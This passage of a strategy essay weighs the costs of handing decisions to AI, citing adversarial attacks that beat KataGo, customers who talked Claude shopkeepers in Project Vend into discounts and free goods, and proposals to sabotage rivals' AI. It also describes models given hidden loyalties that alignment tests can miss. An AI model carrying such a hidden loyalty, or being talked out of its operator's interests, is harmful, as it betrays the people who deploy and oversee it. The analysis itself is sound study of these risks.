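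The adversary soon learned to lure KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. With 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

So they trained a new adversary that got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It beat the original KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

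Yet the adversary that beat KataGo was a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat. A's model could likewise make better purchases than B's manager on every ordinary day and still lose to a mediocre supplier that has practised against it. A long record of success doesn't rule this out. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

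People could also learn the trick and use it against other programs. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against, but people who understood the idea used it to beat several other programs. So if a rival practises on an imperfect copy of A's model, the exact moves may fail against A while the general idea still works.

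In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By the following May, the old adversary had almost stopped winning. The researchers then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before, and it won 47% of games against the patched program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

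Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried harder to defend KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A new adversary won 91% of games against the patched December 2023 version, using a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which the attacker looked for a weakness and the defender trained against it. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the defender, beat it in 81% of games. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness.

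These defences helped. When the final defender examined 65,536 positions per move, its strongest attacker won only 42% of games, and that attacker had taken 26% as much computing as the defender. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and their target didn't change while they practised attacking it. But the defenders had advantages that A lacks. Go has simple rules and few legal moves, whereas a supplier can put almost anything in an email. The researchers also already knew the main trick, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid.

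### A shopkeeper that customers could talk round

Language models have a weakness that Go programs don't, because opponents can argue with them. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers' messages. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, used other people's discounts to bargain down their own prices, and got a tungsten cube for free. When one asked why the shop gave employees 25% off even though nearly all its customers were employees, the model announced a plan to stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop lost money, most of all on metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid.

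Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models and better tools. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most helpful changes was requiring the AI to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which needs no human. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the AI executive granted about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused, and refunds tripled. The executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

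Customers also found new tricks. One convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive, and the model then announced that an employee named Mihir had won the job. Another proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January. Both AI agents were ready to sign it until a colleague told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

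Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test an AI shopkeeper, and they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000. Anthropic had deliberately added no special defences, and these customers were competing to fool the shop, which most customers don't do. A person did have to approve the shopkeeper's purchases, so customers targeted its selling prices, which nobody approved. A rival that requires human approval for only some decisions should expect opponents to look for the ones that don't need it.

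Newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. Andon Labs, the company that helped Anthropic set up the shop, opened a café in Stockholm in 2026 and put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge. In about two months the café spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000, according to a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026). Andon Labs blamed over-ordering and how easy the model was to fool, but didn't say how much each had cost. Results improved modestly after an OpenAI model replaced Gemini.

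### Agents that bargain with agents

If other firms also delegate their sales or purchasing, A's model will often face another model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees, whose AI agents spent a week buying and selling the employees' belongings without asking anyone to approve the deals. In the market where people carried out the agreed trades, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

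In two parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

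People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lose significant amounts to stronger ones. These results show that A needs a model at least as good as its suppliers', and that A may not find out if it doesn't have one. They don't show that full delegation is a handicap in itself, since Opus did well without any human approval.

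Some agents also keep going back to sellers who treat them badly. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets where sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. In some set-ups, AI buyers kept approaching sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market. A seller who discovered this could overcharge them as long as nobody intervened.

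*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that agents which infer an opponent's strategy from past play and plan ahead will eventually learn the best response to it. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof holds under certain assumptions and for games that go on forever. In practice, A has to survive long enough to learn, and a supplier may switch to a new trick once the old one stops working. An agent that learns from experience can also be misled by it. For instance, a supplier could treat it well on fifty small orders to gain its trust, then cheat it on a large one.

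### Pedestrians and cautious cars

Driverless cars have driven among the public for years, so they offer a test outside offices and laboratories. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to predict how people would treat them. Crossing in front of a car is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both suffer badly if neither gives way. Most pedestrians wait because a human driver might be distracted or drunk. If a car always stops, they can step out whenever they like. According to a UC Santa Cruz summary, he concluded that this disadvantage would slow the cars in cities and might slow their adoption.

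Some evidence supports the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reports an Australian survey of 493 people, who were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023) reports a virtual reality study. People walked straight out when a yellow light signalled that a car had seen them and would stop, and they waited longer when some groups of cars signalled that they wouldn't stop.

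On real streets, the cars didn't keep yielding so readily. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's attempts to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for him about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts, according to his account in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* Other road users still found the cars timid, and *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo set out to make them "confidently assertive". A Waymo manager told Bindley that the company couldn't have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. Waymo still reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers have. The cars' timidity was therefore a real weakness, but Waymo had time to change the policy, and the main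 harm until then was delay.

An automated car can deter pedestrians from exploiting it with only a small chance of not stopping. Suppose a pedestrian loses ten seconds by waiting, and a collision would be as bad for them as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worse than waiting if the chance that the car won't stop is above 1 in 100,000. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, programmed a real vehicle to choose at random between slowing down and keeping its speed, and asked 27 people to cross in front of it 20 times each. The pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43%. The experiment had no vehicle that always gave way for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the randomness helped. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and people behaved as though a collision would be no worse than losing three seconds.

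Pedestrians exploited the vehicle's human operator, who could stop it immediately and had to do so three times. Each time, the pedestrian later admitted to testing the operator on purpose and said they wouldn't have been so aggressive without that safeguard.

### People are predictable too

B's manager can be predictable too. If suppliers learn that he never questions an invoice below £1,000, they can split a large overcharge into small ones. Bureaucracies publish many of their rules, and people who deal with one for long learn which forms it approves. An opponent could learn much the same about B as about A, so predictability reduces A's edge only to the extent that A is easier to predict than B.

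Machines are also better at choosing randomly. A guard who tries to alternate unpredictably between two warehouses tends to switch too often, because three nights in a row at the same one doesn't feel random. If he switches on 60% of nights, he spends equal time at both, but a thief who always goes to the warehouse he guarded the night before succeeds 60% of the time. A random-number generator avoids this problem, as long as nobody can see or reconstruct its output. A should have its model use one instead of asking the model to pick "at random", since the model's own choices may follow a pattern.

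On the other hand, a story that fools A's model will probably fool every copy of it at any hour, whereas one that fools B's manager may not fool his deputy. Whoever finds a story that works on A's model can also tell everyone else, which is roughly how the ring trick spread among Go players.

Human sign-off reduces the damage only if the person notices something wrong. A colleague who knew an obscure law stopped the onion contract. But if a supplier adds 2% to each of 500 invoices, each price still looks plausible to the manager, much as the employees with the weaker model saw nothing odd about their deals. Software that compares all the invoices with market prices would reveal the overcharge, and both A and B can use it.

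Predictability can even be an advantage, because a threat or promise works only if others believe it. If A's software matches every price cut within seconds and no manager can overrule it, rivals gain little by cutting their prices and may not bother. Customers would then pay more, and a regulator might object. Rivals could also exploit the rule by cutting the price of a part that they hardly sell but A sells in bulk, so that A loses more money than they do. Automated threats between states in a crisis work the same way, but a miscalculation there would have far worse consequences.

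### When exploitation cancels a lead in speed

How long A can afford to keep the same policy depends on how fast opponents learn it. Suppose that speed earns A an extra g on each purchase compared with B, and that a supplier needs m purchases to learn how to exploit A's model. After that, each purchase costs A an amount x more than the same trick would cost B. If x is greater than g, A's edge is gone once it has made

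N = xm/(x − g)

purchases without changing its policy. With g at £50, x at £200 and m at 100, N is about 133. A firm that makes 100 purchases a month from that supplier has to fix the weakness within about 40 days. One that makes a purchase a week has two and a half years. If x is smaller than g, exploitation reduces A's edge but never removes it.

The formula assumes that the supplier learns by dealing with A. If the supplier can practise on a copy of A, m falls to zero and A loses money from the first exploited purchase. A wartime enemy could prepare the same way and save the trick for the most important battle, so A would have no earlier losses to learn from. A could make practice harder by training its own private version of a model, though KataGo's weakness also appeared in several separately built Go programs.

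Updating quickly helps only if the update removes the weakness. KataGo's developers knew what the ring trick looked like and trained against it for months, but attackers found new versions using a fraction of the computing power. When A can't fix a weakness, it can still limit x, for example by capping how much its software can spend with any one supplier in a day. The cap would also stop A from buying up all the spare chips after a factory fire, which was one of the main benefits of its speed.

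## How would the public, allies and rivals respond?

Lost support, the last factor, depends on whether other people accept software making A's decisions, while speed, errors and exploitation depend on how well the software makes them. For example, A can't buy up spare chips unless a supplier will sell to it, a bank will lend it the money and an insurer will cover the stock.

Legitimacy is people's belief that whoever makes a decision has the right to make it. It is useful because paying people to comply, or forcing them, costs more. Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their view of the authorities' legitimacy influenced their obedience more than their fear of punishment did. If 95% of a country's taxpayers pay unprompted, and that share falls to 85% when the tax office hands its rulings to AI, the office has to chase three times as many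 people. A firm may have to pay more to borrow. If a bank distrusts A's software and charges one percentage point more on a £10 million loan, A pays an extra £100,000 a year, which is its profit on 200 purchases that earn £500 each.

### Who answers for the decision?

If a manager at B approves a ruinous order, the bank can question that manager and the owner can fire them. At A, the bank can question only the owner, who may not know why the model approved the order.

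Courts tend to make an AI system's owner pay for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved relatives, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, reports that California police can now cite the company that owns a driverless car for its traffic violations. Firms already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, so this liability alone adds little to A's costs. A could be worse off where a case depends on whether anyone took reasonable care, since nobody at A reviewed the decision. In war the question becomes whom to prosecute, which paying compensation doesn't settle.

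Staff can also refuse to take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers. Losing an ally could be more serious. A government that lends its airbases for strikes has to defend those strikes in its own parliament, and it may want an officer's word on how its ally will choose targets, which no officer in a fully delegated army could give.

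### What people think of AI decision-makers

Experiments suggest that many people object to a machine making the decision, as well as to its mistakes. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked leaving moral decisions to machines even when the decisions turned out well. They minded less when the machine only advised, which is roughly the arrangement of a rival that keeps humans in charge.

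This objection could weaken, though. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that Americans considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that the gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and made its reasons easier to understand. A could offer its suppliers hearings and clearer explanations without employing anyone. Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries were developing them, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. If that still holds, public opposition would weaken as competition intensified.

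These experiments are old by AI standards, and people who now use AI daily may feel differently. Delegation might even gain support where people distrust their officials. In IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2021), 51% of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm.

Two governments have since given AI a formal role. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would end corruption in government tenders. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. The same year, the United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member. Both governments kept a person accountable for the result, so neither case shows how citizens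 would treat a government with no such person.

### Waymo on California's freeways

Waymo began offering passengers driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026, some of its cars drove into construction zones. California restricted the company's freeway driving, and Waymo made changes and paused freeway rides nationwide until late July.

The changes didn't work well enough. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running or testing driverless cars on freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it again paused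 driverless freeway rides in all its markets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

Overall, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for people driving in the same areas, a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. The human figure includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to police, and without it the reduction would be about 74%. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

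The 82% figure doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways, so California may or may not have banned cars that were safer than the drivers who replaced them. Waymo's good record at city junctions also doesn't protect a road worker in a closed lane. Despite the company's very good average, the regulator wouldn't tolerate a particular fault that the company had already tried to fix.

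When three human drivers ignore traffic cones, the state can punish those three without closing the freeways to everyone else. Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and the natural remedy is to stop the whole fleet. An actor that is alone in handing all its decisions to AI, and runs them all on one model, is in the same position. It could lose permission to use AI for any decision after a single fault, whereas a firm with a hundred managers would usually lose only the manager at fault.

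Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. He also pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the safety record from its past miles may not apply to the cars now on the road.

The damage to Waymo is limited so far. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. But 55% of its driverless miles have been in California, which gives one state's regulator a great deal of power over the whole company. Its former competitor Cruise did much worse. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its owner,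 General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year.

A simple calculation shows how much interruptions like these could matter. If a lone delegator works R times as fast as a restrained rival but has to stop for a share q of the time, it gets R(1 − q) times as much done. Its lead disappears when

q = 1 − 1/R

or 38% of the time if R is 1.6, and 66% if R is 2.9. Waymo's freeway service lost about two months of its first year, or 17%, before the November bar. An actor that can put people back in charge during a suspension loses less, and Waymo has kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If A has let its buyers go, it has nobody to put back.

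### Coalitions, exclusion and sabotage

Nobody can order a great power to stop the way a regulator can order a firm to, so its rivals would have to stop it themselves, preferably before its advantage became decisive. They might form a coalition, whose chances of success would depend on its members' combined size and how united they stayed. They could also refuse to supply the leading power, much as the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

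Rivals could also sabotage the leader's AI. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could retaliate. Under MAIM, states would act earlier, disabling a rival's project before it could produce an AI that would let the rival dominate them. They would begin by spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally missile strikes.

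In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy targets. The data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They say an attack would be most clearly justified against a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation with full autonomy. This would be full delegation inside an AI developer. If rivals treated it as grounds for attack, dropping human sign-off could itself provoke sabotage.

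Rivals would have to notice before they could respond, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that they might not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm instead. DeepSeek's R1, which needed far less computing than its American competitors, surprised American officials. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and many laboratories may share the work, making it harder to monitor. Spying could also worsen the rivalry, because an agent who watches a project can steal from it.

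Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A state might miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose an agency flags 90% of real bids and 5% of harmless projects. If one large project in 50 is a real bid, about 73% of the agency's alarms are false.

Human sign-off is even harder to observe than an algorithm, since satellite photographs of a data centre don't show who approves decisions. Even after METR's study inside Anthropic, outsiders dispute how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence, so it might treat a developer that keeps humans in charge as though it had delegated everything. In that case, restraint would not protect the developer from sabotage, and the threat would not be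 a drawback specific to delegation. A restrained developer would gain from its restraint only if it could prove that humans were in charge, for instance by letting inspectors in.

Whether rivals would have time to act depends on how fast the leader's AI improves. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals enough time. They concede that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks, but argue that the race would create this danger even if no one had proposed MAIM. That is a fair defence of the proposal, but it leaves the risk that rivals would misjudge when to attack.

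A different objection concerns the leader's incentives. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assess MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The threat would then give it no reason to stop. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that sabotage works, and D whatever the state loses beyond the project itself. Racing pays on average unless

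pD > (1 − p)V

If a racer would lose nothing by being sabotaged, even a small chance of success is worth taking. If sabotage works 80% of the time, deterring the racer requires that it lose more from being sabotaged than a quarter of what it would gain from success, and that gain might be world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its rivals could escalate further. Even if the threat of sabotage fails to deter a leader, the sabotage itself could shorten the leader's head start, at a considerable risk of war.

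Two of those researchers, Mueller and Mazarr, have also proposed ways to reduce the danger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states should make themselves resilient. Mazarr adds mutual restraint and assurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A country that expects to withstand whatever its rival's AI does first has less reason to attack a data centre on suspicion alone.

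### An actor that needs fewer people

Support matters less to an actor whose AI can do its supporters' work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) sets out the most worrying version of this argument. Anyone who seizes power by force has so far needed soldiers to control the streets and officials to run the ministries, and these people can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could replace the soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. AI tax inspectors could also pursue the reluctant 15% of taxpayers at little cost.

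Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of state could replace officers and civil servants with AI that is openly loyal to him. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other people's systems. Or someone who helps to build a model could give it a loyalty that would stay hidden until the army had deployed it.

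An AI's secret loyalties also endanger the actor that delegates to it. A general who wants to turn a human army against its government has to win over many officers, any of whom might report him. If one model runs the army, a single engineer might be able to turn it by tampering with the model. The ruler may not detect this, since standard alignment tests can miss misaligned models. He no longer needs his soldiers' consent, but he depends completely on whoever trained the AI. One proposed safeguard is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, which would partly replace the check that human soldiers provided.

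The cost of losing support from insiders may therefore rise at first and then fall. Suppose an actor has delegated a share d of its work, people do the rest, and the share of them who refuse to cooperate grows in proportion to d. The work lost is then

kd(1 − d)

where k measures how strongly people object. The loss is greatest when the actor has delegated half its work, because it has angered many people and still needs them. If k is 0.4, it loses 10% of its work at that point, 3.6% when it has delegated nine-tenths, and nothing once it has delegated everything. This simple model assumes that the AI can really do all the work and that objectors only stay away. They might instead strike, leak documents or vote the government out while they still can.

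Unlike employees, outsiders can still refuse to cooperate after AI has replaced a firm's staff. A distributor with no employees still needs chip makers to sell to it, customers to buy from it and a government to let it trade. The harm a firm suffers from losing support therefore probably doesn't fall much as it delegates more to AI, and it could rise. A state has a better chance of escaping that harm, because it makes its own laws and might eventually build its own chips, weapons and power stations. Until it does, it still depends on foreign suppliers, who have more reason to refuse as AI replaces the people in its army and civil service.

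## Did early adopters of new ways of war gain decisive advantage?

An army that handed its decisions to AI would be adopting a new way of fighting before its rivals, as many armies have done. Their wars give some idea of how long such a lead lasts and what an army can win with it.

In *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), the military strategist Andrew Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. In a military revolution, an armed force combines new technology, weapons and other systems that use it, new operating methods and a new organisation, and its fighting power often grows tenfold or more. In the German armoured warfare of 1939–41, the technology included better engines and radios, and the systems were tanks and aircraft. The method was to break through at one point and keep driving into the enemy's rear. The new organisation was the panzer division,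 which put tanks, infantry and artillery under one commander.

Armies usually get new weapons long before they change their methods and organisation. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes the same delay in factories that adopted electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories to suit. Electricity therefore didn't have its full effect on productivity until the 1920s, though it had reached industry in the 1870s.

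New military methods also threaten people's authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers didn't want people on land giving them orders at sea. New units also tend to do badly in early trials, when their equipment still breaks down and their members are learning to work together. This gives opponents of change an argument for keeping the old units.

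Britain had the weapons and the ideas for armoured warfare before Germany did. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly 500 British tanks broke through a 12-kilometre stretch of the German front within hours, but the British had made no plans to exploit such a rapid success, as *Cavalry to Computer* recounts. British theorists then spent years working out how tanks should fight, but the army never reorganised to fight that way. The peace treaty of 1919 had taken away Germany's tanks and aircraft, so its officers had no large stock of old equipment to protect and were freer to start again.

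Handing all decisions to AI is mostly a change in methods and organisation, so the most relevant wars are those in which both sides had the new weapons but only one had reorganised to use them.

### Six early leads

| Innovation | Length of lead | What it won | How rivals answered | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | 3 to 5 years | No war or territory | Germany built its own | No |
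| German armoured warfare, 1939–41 | About 3 years | Most of continental Europe | Copied the methods and built more tanks | Against France, but not against the Allies together |
| Carrier aviation, 1941–45 | None between the US and Japan | Japan's early conquests, then American control of the Pacific | The US outbuilt Japan; other navies later relied on submarines and missiles | Only with a much larger economy |
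| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | 4 years | Helped to end the war with Japan | The Soviet Union built its own bomb | No |
| Precision strike, 1991 | 20 years or more | Kuwait, and quick victories over weaker armies | Fought as insurgents and eventually copied | Only in conventional wars with weaker states |
| Drones in Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Longer than the 44-day war | Most of the land Azerbaijan had lost in the 1990s | Armenia found no answer in time | Yes, but only against Armenia |

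Germany's defeat of France in 1940 comes closest to a contest in which one side delegates decisions and the other does not. France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. But Germany concentrated its tanks, fitted most of them with radios and let junior commanders act without waiting for orders. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser describes a French general near Sedan who spent the night of 13 May waiting for orders to counter-attack. His tanks moved the next morning, but the Germans reached the high ground first. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

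The slow approval of orders was not the only reason for France's defeat. France had also sent its best mobile forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands, away from the main attack. Still, the defeat is among the best examples of an army losing to an opponent that had similar weapons but made decisions faster.

*The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002), an assessment written for the Pentagon in 1992, calls this a decisive military advantage and dates Germany's dominance on land to 1939–1942. The advantage was decisive against France, but Britain fought on, the Soviet Union survived enormous losses, and other armies hurried to imitate the German methods, as a Lawfare review of Krepinevich's later work notes. Together, Germany's enemies were still able to defeat it in 1945.

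HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship, had the firepower of two or three earlier ones but gave Britain a much smaller advantage than that suggests. It made every existing battleship obsolete, and Britain had the most of them. Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's advantage. Germany could now compete in new ships without first matching Britain's fleet of old ones. An army with excellent officers could lose its advantage in the same way by showing its rivals that AI can replace officers.

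*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that Germany copied Britain's Dreadnought in three to five years, even though the German navy had at first ignored intelligence about the ship and obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets. Britain nevertheless kept control of the sea because it had more dreadnoughts, according to War on the Rocks. Its ability to build and pay for more ships protected it, and it had that ability before it launched the Dreadnought in 1906.

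The history of aircraft carriers is similar. The United States and Japan both reorganised their navies around them between the world wars. Britain, an early leader, fell behind, partly because its air force controlled the aircraft on the navy's ships. Japan's carriers were devastating in the first months of the Pacific war, although its economy was less than a fifth the size of America's. But the United States commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before the war ended, far more than Japan could build.

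The American nuclear monopoly was perhaps the most lopsided lead in weapons that any great power has had over another. Yet in June 1948, when the United States had only about 50 bombs, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in food and coal. In 1949 a secret American study, the Harmon report, concluded that attacking 70 Soviet cities wouldn't by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army's advance into western Europe. A few months later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. By then, American leaders would have needed to start a long and terrible war to turn their lead into a decisive advantage.

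Precision weapons gave the United States its longest lead. In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led forces freed Kuwait after a 100-hour ground war. Krepinevich thought at the time that this was only an early glimpse of a revolution, because American forces hadn't much changed their doctrine or organisation. They had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in 1972 as they did in the Gulf War. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, credits this technical advantage with a "decisive conventional overmatch" against regional adversaries for more than two decades. The publisher's description of Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory* refers to a near monopoly that has now ended. But an enemy could avoid a conventional war, as the Taliban did by fighting as insurgents for 20 years before retaking Afghanistan in 2021.

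Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy large numbers of tanks, guns and air defences in the autumn of 2020 in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan also spent about three times as much on its armed forces as Armenia. Infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha, the war's main prize, after climbing up to it and fighting partly in fog, when drones were of little use. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day, and nearly all of its roughly 100,000 Armenians fled. Azerbaijan gained no comparable advantage over Russia or Iran. People also still controlled the drones in 2020, so the war did not test the effect of removing human sign-off.

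### Conquests that rivals couldn't reverse

Colonial wars are better evidence that an early adopter can win everything. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed roughly 11,000 opponents and lost 48 soldiers. Britain then ruled Sudan, nominally with Egypt, for more than half a century.

The Sudanese had no factories that could make machine guns, and European governments had agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms to much of Africa. No powerful ally came to their aid. Britain occupied the country straight away, so there was no second war a few years later in which the Sudanese could use what they had learned.

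The advantage of modern guns depended heavily on who could buy them. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had acquired tens of thousands of modern rifles, some of them from Italy. When Italy invaded, his much larger army destroyed the Italian force at Adwa in 1896, and Ethiopia stayed independent. By 1914 all the great powers had machine guns, and the result was four years of trench warfare.

The advantage from early artillery grew with use. From the 1420s, cannon could bring down castle walls that had once held until the defenders ran out of food. Krepinevich describes a snowball effect in which the richest rulers used cannon to subdue weaker neighbours and rebellious nobles, took over their revenues and bought more cannon. Nobles who lost their castles this way had no means of catching up. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of military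 equipment.

Cannon gave the French crown a decisive advantage over its own nobles, but not over Spain or the rest of Europe. After French cannon overwhelmed Italian cities in the 1490s, Italian engineers designed low, thick forts that could withstand cannon fire, and sieges became slow again.

So the early adopters that won lasting victories had opponents who could neither copy nor counter the innovation, and they seized what those opponents would have needed to fight again. Today's leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, chip supplies and intelligence services, so they are far better able to resist an early adopter than Sudan was in 1898. A small country without its own AI industry may not be much better able to resist than Sudan was.

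### Why some leads last

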